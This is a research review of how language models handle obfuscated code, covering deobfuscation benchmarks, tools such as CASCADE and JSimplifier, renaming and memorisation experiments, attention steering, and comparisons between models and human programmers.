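*Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks* tests whether models restore code better when the prompt sets out a procedure than when it makes a simple request. The procedure is to find the dispatcher, follow the variable that selects the next block, work out which conditions never change, rebuild the order of steps, and delete the leftover code. The researchers tested five models on 12 C programs, including merge sort and Huffman coding, and removed revealing names and comments before obfuscating them.

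The structural score is based on the number of edits needed to turn one program's control-flow graph, a map of its blocks and jumps, into the other's. The behavioural score applies BLEU to the programs' printed output. The detailed prompt raised both scores for every model with scores to compare. On opaque predicates from the obfuscator Tigress, it raised GPT-5's score for matching output from 69.7% to 99.0% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 32.0% to 72.4%.

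Besides asking the model to work step by step, the prompt included examples of common opaque predicates and explained why their values never change. The researchers acknowledge that these examples may account for part of the gain. The test programs are also textbook algorithms that any large model has seen many times, so a model that recognised merge sort could have written it out from memory without deobfuscating the code.

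A second experiment is more informative because it varied the amount of obfuscation, adding up to 40 opaque branches to each program. On the nine simpler programs, GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, scored about the same however many branches were added, while o3 produced no valid program beyond 20. On the three more complex programs, GPT-5's scores held steady up to 20 branches and then declined, and its score for matching output fell below 0.8 at 40.

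Feng and Saha gave models facts about the program instead of a procedure. The facts came from symbolic execution, which runs a program on unknowns rather than specific inputs and records the conditions for each path, for example that x must be greater than 0 to reach a certain line. They trained three models on pairs of obfuscated and original C programs, with and without the output of KLEE, a tool that does this and also generates a test input for each path. The best of the three, GPT-4.1-mini, improved on all four techniques:

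| Technique | Restorations that compile, without KLEE | With KLEE | Semantic score, without KLEE | With KLEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic rewriting | 30 of 32 | 31 of 32 | 86.1 | 94.7 |
| Rewritten branch conditions | 28 of 33 | 31 of 33 | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Flattening | 25 of 33 | 29 of 33 | 71.8 | 79.0 |
| Opaque predicates | 24 of 32 | 25 of 32 | 61.7 | 68.0 |

Adding KLEE's output sometimes reduced compilation success. Codestral's successes on flattening fell from 31 of 33 to 28, and Ministral's on opaque predicates fell from 17 to 11. These results contradict Feng and Saha's claim that the extra facts consistently improved compilation across models.

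Feng and Saha's semantic score compares how many tests KLEE generates for the original and for the restoration, not what the programs output. A restoration of `count_even` that counted odd numbers could get full marks because it would have just as many paths. They also ran KLEE on the original programs, which an analyst facing obfuscated code wouldn't have. Their results therefore show that a model can use accurate facts about a program, but not that anyone could extract such facts from the obfuscated version. They note that symbolic execution often fails on obfuscated code because the number of paths grows too large.

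### Giving the model a smaller job

Some systems avoid these problems by using ordinary software to rewrite the code and the model for only one narrow part. Google's design is the most cautious, and *CASCADE* (Jiang, Kovuri and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company already uses it for malware analysis.

CASCADE targets Obfuscator.IO, which it describes as the JavaScript obfuscator most popular with malware developers. The obfuscator moves a program's strings into one shuffled table and replaces each with a call that fetches it by number. To run, the obfuscated program must contain the code that unshuffles the table and fetches from it, so an analyst who finds that code can use it to recover the strings.

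Google's model Gemini only finds the code that holds, unshuffles and reads the table of strings. CASCADE splits the file into numbered statements, and Gemini returns the numbers of the relevant ones. CASCADE then runs those functions in an isolated environment, and a compiler tool replaces each call that fetches a string with the string it returns. On about 12,000 files that the researchers had obfuscated themselves, Gemini found the right functions 99.56% of the time. On average, the rewriting recovered 945 strings per file in two seconds. Guzmán Lorenzo cites a success rate of 98.93% for CASCADE on the obfuscator's standard output.

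Jiang and colleagues don't let Gemini write the restored code, because a single reversed condition can change what a program does and proving that two programs are equivalent is difficult. They use Gemini to find these functions because hand-written rules break when an attacker changes a trivial detail, such as how a loop condition is written. This design makes CASCADE more reliable but limits what it can restore. It recovers strings, including the names of the browser functions that a script calls, but it doesn't restore variable names or undo flattening.

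JSimplifier, a tool built by Zhou and colleagues, first uses conventional software to repair the syntax, simplify the code by rule and run selected fragments in isolation. A language model then replaces the meaningless names. The paper's headline figure of 100% correctness refers to valid syntax. To check whether the tool preserved behaviour, the researchers compared control-flow and data-flow graphs for 100 benign programs and inspected doubtful cases by hand. They found that it had done so for 83 of the programs.

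The model's renaming was the main cause of the 17 failures. Renaming can break a JavaScript program, even though it looks safe, because the program can create and share variables in ways that only become clear when it runs. The model sometimes missed such a connection, and the renamed code then referred to a variable that no longer existed.

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues had models restore the same 100 programs on their own. OpenAI's o1 returned valid code for 35, and 26 of those kept their behaviour.

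JSimplifier reduced Halstead length by 88.2% on heavily obfuscated programs from JsDeObsBench, but by only 5.66% on a random sample of 1,000 real malicious scripts. Benchmark obfuscators add a lot of padding that a tool can strip out, and real scripts evidently contain much less that is easy to remove.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether restored code helped people, which is rare in this field. Nine participants, from undergraduates to security researchers, analysed raw and restored scripts. With JSimplifier's versions, novices were 12.7% more accurate and the intermediate group took 47.7% less time. Each group had three people, so these figures are only suggestive, but unlike Halstead's counts, they directly measure usefulness to a reader.

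### Which techniques cost models most

The hardest technique differs between benchmarks. In JsDeObsBench it was hiding strings. On average, the six models preserved behaviour in 47% of programs with hidden strings, compared with 52% for dead code, 58% for flattening, 69% for neutral renaming and 79% for removing whitespace. This ranking mostly reflects the weaker models, since GPT-4o scored between 95% and 98% on every technique.

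Feng and Saha found opaque predicates hardest, and in BinDeObfBench, DeepSeek-R1 fell furthest below the untouched code on opaque predicates. The prompting study's results were mixed. Given a simple prompt and code obfuscated with Tigress, GPT-5 did worse on opaque predicates than on flattening (69.7% against 80.0%), while DeepSeek-V2 did better (68.0% against 59.6%).

The hardest cases involved large programs. Hidden strings produced the longest programs in JsDeObsBench, and opaque predicates produced the largest in Feng and Saha's material. Scores also fell in every study that stacked techniques or added branches. Length also predicted success for the students in Regano and colleagues' study, so people and models may share this difficulty. Opaque predicates may be an exception, as they hardly hindered the students in Ceccato and colleagues' study, who could run the program and watch which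 branches it took. The models in these benchmarks could not do this, so the contrast may come from the working conditions rather than from any difference between people and models.

The newest models in these benchmarks date from 2025 and are no longer current. One of them, GPT-5, was already close to perfect on small programs when given good instructions. The absolute scores are probably out of date, and the order of difficulty may be too.

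### Wrong restorations often look right

Some failures are obvious, such as when a model refuses, repeats its instructions, stops halfway or leaves out a definition that the program needs in order to compile. These failures waste time but are unlikely to mislead anyone, and they become more common as obfuscation gets heavier.

Other failures produce code that looks correct. In one case from Chen and colleagues, the original program joined three parts of its input in the order 2, 0, 1. The model misread two encoded numbers and produced tidy code that joined the parts in the order 1, 0, 2. Nothing in the restored code would make a reader suspicious, because either order is reasonable.

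Readability scores don't help separate these from correct restorations. On arithmetic rewriting, Feng and Saha gave Ministral's restorations a higher average readability score than GPT-4.1-mini's (60.9 against 57.5), although only 9 of Ministral's 33 restorations compiled, compared with 31 of GPT-4.1-mini's 32.

None of these benchmarks tested whether people would accept wrong restorations, so it is unknown how often one would deceive an analyst. But the errors can be hard to catch even with tests. *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks* includes a function that computes the height of a binary tree, a structure in which each item has at most two branches below it. The original function takes the larger of the two branches' heights and adds one. The model's version was short and clean and it compiled, but it added the two heights together instead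 of taking the larger, so it counted the items in the tree. For an item with two others directly below it, the correct height is 2, but the restored function returns 3. For three items in a single chain, both functions return 3, so a test that used only chains would miss the error.

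## Experiments that change names or structure and test what models understand

Some experiments are simpler than code restoration because the model only has to work out what a program does, not write a new version. Researchers change one kind of cue in a program without changing its behaviour, then ask the model the same question about both versions. If a model usually predicts the output of `count_even` correctly but usually fails when the function is renamed `f`, the name was helping it.

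The average drop in accuracy over many programs measures how much a model's success depended on the cue, but not why it did. The name may have given the model information it needed, or it may have triggered a memory of the same program from training. The replacement may be so odd that the model misreads it, or the scoring may favour answers that use the original words. A small drop is ambiguous too, because a model can recognise a famous algorithm from its structure without following the steps.

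### Summaries without names

In *When Names Disappear*, Le and colleagues replaced the names in two collections of Python code and asked four models to summarise the code. One collection, ClassEval, contains classes (bundles of related functions) written for everyday purposes such as games. The other, LiveCodeBench, contains solutions to programming-contest problems. The scores are out of 100.

| Model | Classes, original | Classes, no names | Contest programs, original | Contest programs, no names |
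|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

One of the classes implements the game Minesweeper. With the original names, GPT-4o recognised the game and explained how a player wins. Without them, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. For a contest function that turns a string into a palindrome, it gave essentially the same summary with or without the original names. Le and colleagues attribute this to the contest programs' terse style. Variable names in those programs have a median length of about two characters, compared with eight in ClassEval, so a reader already has to rely on structure.

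I think the drop in scores on classes mostly measures lost information. The reference summaries state what the programmer intended, and the names may be the only part of the code that shows this. "Updates a grid and increases the neighbouring cells" is accurate, but it scores badly against a reference that mentions Minesweeper. A person would probably struggle too. GPT-4o graded every summary, including its own, but any bias towards its own summaries should affect both versions of the code and so largely cancel out of the drop.

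### Predicting outputs under four kinds of renaming

Output prediction is a stricter test because the right answer doesn't depend on the names. Accuracy still fell in a preliminary experiment, from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval and from 85.4% to 71.2% on LiveCodeBench.

The main experiment compared four kinds of renaming on 37 classes and 96 contest programs, all chosen for their complicated branching. Neutral names looked like `var1`, and lookalike names were long strings of nearly identical characters. Unrelated names came from another field, such as the medical `glucagon_d6`, and misleading names suggested the wrong behaviour. The table gives the percentage of first answers that were correct. The averages over the four models are calculated from the published figures.

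| Names | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick | Average, contest programs | Average, classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 80.2 | 90.4 | 85.1 |
| Neutral | 75.5 | 94.5 | 98.6 | 65.3 | 83.5 | 81.4 |
| Lookalike | 68.7 | 88.4 | 91.8 | 56.4 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| Unrelated field | 72.1 | 89.7 | 98.6 | 63.9 | 81.1 | 83.3 |
| Misleading | 82.3 | 93.8 | 97.2 | 75.5 | 87.2 | 81.1 |

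Lookalike names lowered scores the most in both collections. Misleading names lowered them the least on contest programs, where GPT-4o lost less than a point. This is surprising if models simply trust names. It resembles Nguyen and colleagues' finding that students did about as well with misleading names as with neutral ones. The models' averages on the 37 classes are less reliable, since each class is worth 2.7 points.

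### How much of the drop is memory

Le and colleagues suggest that familiar names help models recall memorised code and its outputs. Short public programs are the most likely to be in training data, often with worked examples, so a model could give the right output without working through the code.

They tested this by writing new inputs whose correct outputs differed from the published ones, leaving out functions with only a few possible outputs. They then counted how often each model gave the published output. On contest programs with the original names, GPT-4o gave it 13 times and Llama 4 Maverick 9 times. With lookalike names, the counts fell to 5 for each model. With misleading names, they were 2 for GPT-4o and 3 for Llama 4 Maverick. This is good evidence that both models sometimes recalled an answer.

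Recall doesn't explain most of the drop. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output on contest programs, yet it lost 7.5 points with lookalike names. Misleading names nearly eliminated GPT-4o's old outputs but hardly changed its accuracy, which should have fallen if it had depended on recall. All four kinds of renaming also remove the original names, so if those names mainly helped models recall programs, all four should have lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

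A name can help a model even if it doesn't trigger any memory of the program. The palindrome function in LiveCodeBench is named `makeSmallestPalindrome`, and a model can work out the answer from what those words mean, even for an input it has never seen. Le and colleagues measured the length of variable names, which are short in LiveCodeBench, but function names like this one reveal a lot about what the code does.

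The results in *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fit this pattern. They gave 17 models output-prediction questions from LiveCodeBench and from CruxEval, a set of synthetic functions that are all originally named `f`. Neutral renaming lowered the models' scores by an average of 8.2 points on LiveCodeBench and 2.4 on CruxEval. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the drops were 16.8 and 1.7. These models, from 2024 and early 2025, had to answer without writing out steps, which probably made informative names more useful.

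Lam and colleagues also changed the structure of the programs. Rewriting conditions in a roundabout way lowered scores by only 1.6 points overall, while adding useless code lowered them by 6.5. Useless code had a larger effect on CruxEval (8.0 points) than on LiveCodeBench (3.9) and renaming had the opposite pattern, so a single number for "robustness to obfuscation" would hide these differences.

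Knowing what a model has seen helps separate memory from the difficulty of new names. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) set up such a test for TLA+, a language engineers use to describe how a system should behave in a form that a program can check automatically. The models wrote TLA+ descriptions from English ones. Renaming lowered Claude Opus 4.8's success from 28.3% to 18.2%, but most of that drop came from the marking, which required exact names that the task often didn't mention. When the researchers compared behaviour instead, on the 90 tasks where they could, the drop was 3.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.9 to 7.3), and GPT-5's drop disappeared.

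They then trained two copies of each of two open models, each on a different half of the tasks. On tasks that a copy had not seen in this training, renaming still lowered the Qwen model's score by 4.9 points. It lowered the Gemma model's by 1.3, which could be chance. Some of the drop may still come from recall, because nobody outside the companies knows everything in the models' earlier training data. Writing specifications is also a different task from reading code, so the size of the drop may differ there. But the experiment makes it hard to treat a drop after renaming as proof of memorisation. The marking problem doesn't affect output prediction, where the answer is a value, but a similar problem may affect the class summaries.

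In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) made small changes to the inputs of eight open models on 19 benchmarks and measured how sharply performance fell. They acknowledge the same ambiguity in their results, since a sharp fall can mean either that the model memorised the original or that it lacks the knowledge to handle the variant. Sensitivity to these changes was low for summarising code and much higher for writing tests, so a result about memory on one task may not hold for another.

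The remaining possible explanation is unfamiliar input. A model receives code as tokens, and a strange name splits into strange tokens. In *TokDrift*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) isolated this effect by changing only spacing and the style of names, such as `sortedLst` to `sorted_lst`. They tested nine models on fixing bugs, summarising code and translating it. No single change moved average accuracy by more than 2.9 points, but about 6% of the best model's answers switched between right and wrong.

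Unusual tokenization therefore seems too weak to explain why GPT-4o lost 14 points with lookalike names and Llama lost 24. But an extra space is a much milder change than a page of lookalikes, where the reader has to keep several almost identical strings apart. I'd guess that this difficulty explains much of the loss, and people would probably have the same trouble.

Recall accounts for some answers from some models. The information in function names and the difficulty of telling names apart seem to matter more, although no experiment has measured all three on the same programs.

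### When a wrong name suggests a particular answer

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, gave each program the names from an unrelated one, which made the tempting wrong answer predictable. They then asked models to choose between a description of the program itself and one of the program that had supplied the names.

| Names | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | GPT-4o-mini |
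|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Neutral | 81.4% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| Borrowed from another program | 52.4% | 73.3% | 78.7% | 76.1% |

Three of the four models did almost as well with neutral names, so they could recognise what the code did without help from the names. Borrowed names made them choose the wrong description in more than a fifth of cases. Lost information can't explain these errors, because the neutral names contained even less. The models' written summaries also moved towards the meaning of the borrowed names, though they stayed closer to the right one.

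The effect was much smaller when the answer was clear from the code itself. Shen and colleagues picked 317 variables whose type, such as a number or a list, was clear from nearby code, and gave each a name typical of another type. Accuracy was at most 2.8 points lower than with the original names, and slightly higher for one of the three models tested. None of the changes was statistically significant. This may be why misleading names did little harm in the output-prediction experiment, where a model can get the answer by tracing the steps, without working out what the function is for.

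All these models date from 2023 and 2024, and the question about descriptions explicitly included the tempting wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, also got the meaning right in its comments but the name wrong in its code in Guzmán Lorenzo's single-author case study, which covers only two programs.

### Why strong models can still translate obfuscated code

Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, report much smaller losses. They asked seven models to translate short functions from C++, Go, Java and JavaScript into Python, then ran tests on the translations. The models translated the original code, obfuscated code, or obfuscated code that the same model had first tried to restore. The five obfuscation methods included two kinds of neutral renaming, dead code, and CodeCipher, which learns changes meant to confuse language models.

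| Model | Original | Obfuscated | Restored first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9% | 90.0% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 88.3% | 90.5% | 88.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 76.5% | 73.0% | 60.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 71.8% | 59.6% | 61.8% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.1% | 48.9% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | 53.9% | 67.2% | 56.5% |
| CodeLlama-70B | 16.8% | 15.2% | 3.8% |

The two strongest models stayed at about 90% accuracy on obfuscated code. Restoring the code first lowered accuracy for six of the seven models, so a model that can use obfuscated code directly may do better without a restored version.

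Restoration repaired most of GPT-4.1's failures but still lowered its accuracy. Among the functions the model could translate in their original form, restoration fixed 69.8% of those that obfuscation had broken and broke 8.4% of those that had survived. Because far more functions had survived than had broken, restoration broke more than it fixed, and accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.8%. Wen and colleagues call the net effect strongly positive because they subtract one rate from the other without accounting for the sizes of the two groups. The errors could be subtle. When a weaker model restored a Java function that adds up an array, it changed where the loop stopped, so the total would have omitted the last item. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional tool or a stronger model might restore the code more safely.

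The 90% may overstate how well the models understood the code. The 164 problems come from HumanEval, a public collection from 2021, so the models may well have seen the Python solutions. They also received the problem's prompt where there was one, and HumanEval prompts normally explain in English what the function should do. If that explanation survived the obfuscation, a model could have written much of the answer from it. Some scores also seem to depend on more than understanding. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B scored 13 points higher on obfuscated code than on the original, and CodeLlama-70B did far worse than the smaller CodeLlama model, apparently because it wrote long answers with several alternatives.

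Even so, these results and those of Le and colleagues can both be right, partly because the tasks differ. A model can translate `count_even` statement by statement, keeping whatever names it finds, without knowing that the function counts even numbers. A summary has to state that purpose, and to predict the output, a model must track every value.

The effect of renaming also depends on model strength. With neutral names, DeepSeek V3 lost only 0.7 points on output prediction for contest programs, while Llama 4 Maverick lost 14.9. The results for a strong model under mild renaming are therefore similar in both studies.

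The kind of obfuscation also differed. Wen and colleagues did not test flattening, and their renaming used short names such as `v0`, which are easy to tell apart. They compared the methods only on Java, where average accuracy ranged from 53.7% with CodeCipher to 59.9% with dead code, compared with 54.1% on the original code. These methods therefore added little difficulty to this task. The 90% figure is no reason to expect similar accuracy on a large, flattened program.

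### Steering a model's attention

While a model writes an answer, it gives each earlier token an attention weight, which determines how much that token influences the next one. In *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026) changed these weights directly, without retraining the model or altering the code. If changing the weights restores accuracy, the model must have had the information it needed and failed to use it.

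Their system, CodeSteer, first uses conventional program analysis to find the parts of the code that depend on the input and also affect the output. Each token gets a relevance score p from this analysis. If the model's own attention weight for the token is a, the new weight is proportional to

a × (p + ε)^β

where β sets the strength of the steering and ε is a tiny constant that avoids numerical problems. The system then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives 0.6 of its attention to a dead line with relevance 0.1, and 0.4 to a line that matters with relevance 0.9. With β at 1 and ε ignored, the products are 0.06 and 0.36, so the line that matters now gets about 86% of the attention. CodeSteer applies this to roughly a quarter of the attention units in some of the model's later layers.

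Rong and colleagues tested whether four small open models could judge if a statement about a program's output was true, using Java versions of HumanEval and CruxEval. Obfuscation lowered accuracy by 6 to 12 points. The breakdown by technique is for Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 76.5% on the original HumanEval code and 83.1% on the original CruxEval code. Call indirection means routing function calls through extra functions.

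| Technique | HumanEval, obfuscated | HumanEval, steered | CruxEval, obfuscated | CruxEval, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 40.2% | 78.3% | 74.5% | 85.5% |
| Dead code | 70.5% | 76.8% | 66.1% | 77.2% |
| Flattening | 73.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% | 76.1% |
| Call indirection | 72.0% | 75.7% | 77.2% | 83.0% |

Renaming lowered scores by 36 points on HumanEval but only 9 on CruxEval, where the functions already had uninformative names. This matches the difference that Lam and colleagues found. The 40.2% score is suspicious, however, because guessing true or false would score 50%. Some answers may have been unusable rather than mistaken, and Rong and colleagues found malformed output more often when the model was wrong.

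Steering the model's attention brought its accuracy on renamed HumanEval code back to 78.3%, slightly above its score on the original code. Steering restored no names, so neither missing information nor the loss of names as memory cues can fully explain the drop. The model could do the task from the code alone once its attention was on the parts that mattered. Telling it in the prompt which parts those were worked less well than steering in almost every comparison.

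Steered models also wrote longer explanations and went through the code step by step more often, which might have helped on any code, obfuscated or not. One would also need to steer the model on the original programs to tell whether steering repairs the damage from obfuscation or just makes a small model more careful.

Rong and colleagues compare the models' behaviour with how people switch from quick to deliberate thinking when names stop helping. The models' written explanations support this only partly. In a sample of correct answers, the share given without any reasoning fell from 16.1% on the original code to 2.7% on renamed code. But step-by-step tracing didn't become more common until the researchers added steering, and reliance on surface cues rose from 6.3% to 10.7%. The study didn't test people on these tasks, so the comparison is only an analogy.

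A smaller test, on 10 programs per technique from each collection, suggests that steering helps with only some kinds of obfuscation. Opaque predicates lowered accuracy from 73.8% to 63.8%, and steering raised it to 71.3%. Steering made no difference when the obfuscation rewrote arithmetic or reversed branch conditions. Directing the model's attention to the right line evidently helps when the false branch behind an opaque predicate distracts it, but not when rewritten arithmetic makes a relevant line harder to work out.

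Length seems to be a separate problem. On 152 contest programs of 300 to 600 lines, Qwen2.5-7B scored only 36.0% before obfuscation. Obfuscation lowered the score to 33.9%, and steering brought it back to 35.8%.

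## People and models tested on the same code

Experiments on models alone can show what a model depends on, but researchers have to give models and people the same code to find out whether they fail in the same way. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le and colleagues gave seven models the 20 short functions that students had worked through with pencil and paper in a study by Nguyen and colleagues. They gave the models the same five versions of each function and the same inputs.

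### Seven small models and the students' functions

All seven models are open and have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the leading models of 2026. Four are reasoning models, two are coding models trained mostly on code, and one, Llama 3.1, is a general model tuned to follow instructions.

Le and colleagues varied the prompt as well as the code. Their 21 prompts included one that only asked for the output, one that asked the model to simulate the program line by line, one that capped the answer at 50 tokens, and one with distracting code in front. They ran one prompt five times and the other 20 once, so each model answered every version of every function 25 times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over all runs. The last column gives the rank correlation between the model's accuracy and the students'.

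| | Original | Neutral names | Misleading names | Altered control flow | Neutral names and altered control flow | Correlation with students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 | 56.2 | 0.37 |
| SmolLM3-3B (reasoning) | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 | 37.6 | 33.0 | 0.36 |
| Phi-4 Mini (reasoning) | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (reasoning) | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 0.30 |
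| Llama-3.1-8B (instruction-tuned) | 15.6 | 23.4 | 12.4 | 16.8 | 19.8 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B (coding) | 9.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 0.10 |
| CodeLlama-7B (coding) | 12.4 | 13.2 | 9.6 | 10.8 | 11.4 | 0.02 |
| Students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 | 34.1 | 31.1 | |

The best model beat the students on every version, SmolLM3 roughly matched them, and the other five never reached 25%. These averages understate what some of the models could do, because several prompts left them little room to reason. Phi-4 Mini got none of the original functions right when the prompt asked only for the output, but 65% when the prompt asked for a line-by-line simulation and included a worked example. SmolLM3 was right in 38.8% of all its runs and 49.6% of those where it gave a final answer, which implies that about a fifth of its runs ended without one.

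When neutral names replaced the original ones, Llama's accuracy rose from 10% to 30% in JavaScript but fell from 21% to 16% in Python. The students showed the opposite pattern, improving in Python and getting worse in JavaScript. Le and colleagues suggest that small changes to names discourage superficial pattern matching, much as Nguyen and colleagues suggested for the students. If this explanation is right, it applies to the students in Python and to Llama in JavaScript.

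### What the correlation measures

The correlations in the last column compare how the students and a model ranked the versions of the functions by difficulty. With n items and no ties, a rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose students find five functions increasingly hard in the order A, B, C, D, E, and a model finds them increasingly hard in the order A, C, D, E, B. The rank of B differs by 3 and the ranks of C, D and E differ by 1 each, so Σd² is 12 and ρ is 1 − 72/120 = 0.4.

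Across 100 combinations of function and version, the best model's difficulty ranking had a correlation of 0.37 with the students' ranking. The students' ranking therefore accounts for about 14% (0.37 squared) of the variation in the model's ranking. For two combinations picked at random, the one that was easier for the students would also be easier for the model roughly 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

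Some of this looseness arises because each combination has only about six student answers. If half of all students could solve a function, a sample of six would still contain two or fewer correct answers about a third of the time. Such random error pulls a correlation towards zero, so the true correlation is probably higher than 0.37.

The correlation may still have mundane causes. Students got 46% of the Python questions right and 27% of the JavaScript ones. All four reasoning models also did better on Python, while both coding models did slightly better on JavaScript. The published correlations pool the two languages, so this difference alone could produce part of the gap between reasoning and coding models. Guessing could contribute too. At least one of the functions returns only True or False, so confused students and models will both often guess correctly, whereas neither is likely to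 guess 927, the right answer for `fibfib`.

A correlation can be weak evidence of understanding. Phi-4 Mini had the highest correlation of all, 0.47, but its accuracy was about 4%, an average of one correct answer out of 25 for each combination. Its ranking therefore mostly separates combinations it never solved from those it solved occasionally. Le and colleagues take results like this as a sign that weak reasoning models and people have "the same sources of difficulty". But the correlation would look the same if the model's few correct answers were on the easiest functions, regardless of why it found the others hard.

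The difference between reasoning and coding models is also less clear than it looks. Le and colleagues found significant correlations for all four reasoning models and none for the other three. But with 100 combinations, the 95% interval is roughly 0.19 to 0.53 for the correlation of 0.37, and −0.10 to 0.29 for DeepSeek-Coder's 0.10. These intervals overlap, and the true ones are wider because the five versions of a function are not independent. The coding models also date from 2023 and the reasoning models from 2025, so they differ in more than reasoning training.

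Le and colleagues then split the students into three groups by experience. The reasoning models' correlations averaged between 0.24 and 0.30 for each group, with no reliable difference between groups. Each combination had only about two answers per group, so a real difference would have been hard to detect.

### Where code surprises a model and a reader

A single expression can make a function hard to understand. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) looked for such expressions by comparing a model's perplexity with readers' brain activity.

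Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text T of n tokens, it is

PPL(T) = (1 / Pr(T))^(1/n)

where Pr(T) is the probability the model gives to the whole text. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, each given the tokens before it. If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The perplexity of a single token is just one divided by its probability.

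The brain data came from an earlier experiment, in which 24 people read short Java snippets while researchers tracked their eyes and recorded their brains' electrical activity. The snippets came in 72 pairs. Both snippets in a pair did the same thing, but one contained a construct known to confuse programmers. For example, `int R = 3 + V1++;` uses a variable and increases it in the same statement, while the clean version does this in two statements. Some of the other constructs resemble simple forms of obfuscation, such as a value that the next statement overwrites, or a number in an unhelpful notation.

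Abdelsalam and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to find the highest perplexity of any token in each construct. They compared this value with a brain signal that appears at the front of the head 400 to 800 milliseconds after the reader's eyes reach the construct. In ordinary reading, this signal follows words that are plausible but unexpected.

Perplexity was significantly higher in the confusing constructs than in their clean counterparts. It also correlated with the brain signal at 0.47 within the confusing versions, but at 0.05, no better than chance, within the clean ones. So among the confusing constructs, those the model assigned the lowest probability tended to surprise readers most.

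The researchers also did the reverse, using peaks in perplexity to pick out places in the code. There, the correlation with the brain signal was 0.37 in confusing snippets (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.53) and 0.31 in clean ones (0.10 to 0.50). The peaks fell on 46 of the 72 confusing constructs and 27 of their 72 clean counterparts, so a peak is only a weak sign that a construct is confusing.

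None of this code was obfuscated, and the method for finding confusing places would need changes before anyone could use it on obfuscated code. Abdelsalam and colleagues discard perplexity peaks on names, types and control-flow constructs, because names near the start of a snippet are improbable when the model has no context yet, and control-flow constructs cover too much code to pin down the cause. But renaming and flattening change names and control flow. A random name such as `var_bc5a` would have high perplexity when it first appeared, whether or not it confused anybody.

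The study also measured the model's surprise without asking it any questions about the code. A model can give a token a low probability and still predict the program's output correctly. The correlation therefore suggests that models and readers have similar expectations about code, but the brain data can't show whether they make mistakes in the same places. Each construct had at most about 12 usable recordings, so the signal for any one of them is noisy.

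### Time, tokens and memory

Le and colleagues compared effort as well as accuracy, measuring effort by the time students took and the number of tokens a model wrote before its final answer. They found that any obfuscation added about a minute to the students' time and heavier obfuscation added no more, while the models' reasoning kept getting longer as obfuscation increased.

However, obfuscation hardly changed how much the models wrote, which may be the more striking difference. Their correct answers averaged 911 tokens on original code and 976 on code with altered control flow, a rise of 7%, while the students' extra minute was a rise of about 40%. On the heaviest obfuscation, the average for correct answers fell back to 938 tokens, perhaps because the models could solve only the simplest problems. Wrong answers were longer throughout, but they too rose by only 5%. The comparison with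 the students is indirect, because the token counts come from a second set of 50 problems that no student attempted.

Reasoning length varied much more between problems than between levels of obfuscation. Problems with longer reasoning had lower accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.52. Models solved 43–54% of the third of problems with the shortest reasoning, and 20–28% of the third with the longest. Similarly, the students' very slowest answers were often wrong. But once Le and colleagues allowed for differences between problems and between models, the reasoning behind wrong answers was not significantly longer than the reasoning behind right ones. Long reasoning is therefore a sign that a problem is hard, but it helps little in judging whether a particular answer is wrong.

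Tight token limits, which cut reasoning short, reduced the strongest reasoning models' odds of a correct answer to about a twelfth of what they had been. Students who rushed were also more likely to answer wrongly, but the cause is much clearer for the models because the researchers imposed their limits. The failures may still differ in kind, since a hasty student writes down a number such as 15, while a model that runs out of tokens may not reach an answer.

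One prompt told the models to keep a key in memory while they worked, and this made almost no difference. Le and colleagues conclude that models, unlike humans, fail at carrying out the logic rather than at retaining information. This seems too strong, because the model can attend to the key in the prompt at every step, so retaining it is easy. There is also no human result to compare it with, because no student did an equivalent task.

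Another result, however, suggests that models may lose track of a program's state. In the Python versions with altered control flow, models were less accurate when the dispatcher had more states. The correlation was about −0.20, and it held for all seven models. Le and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of reconstructing the order of execution. That is plausible, but the number of states explains only about 4% of the variation in accuracy, and programs that need more states were probably more complicated before obfuscation.

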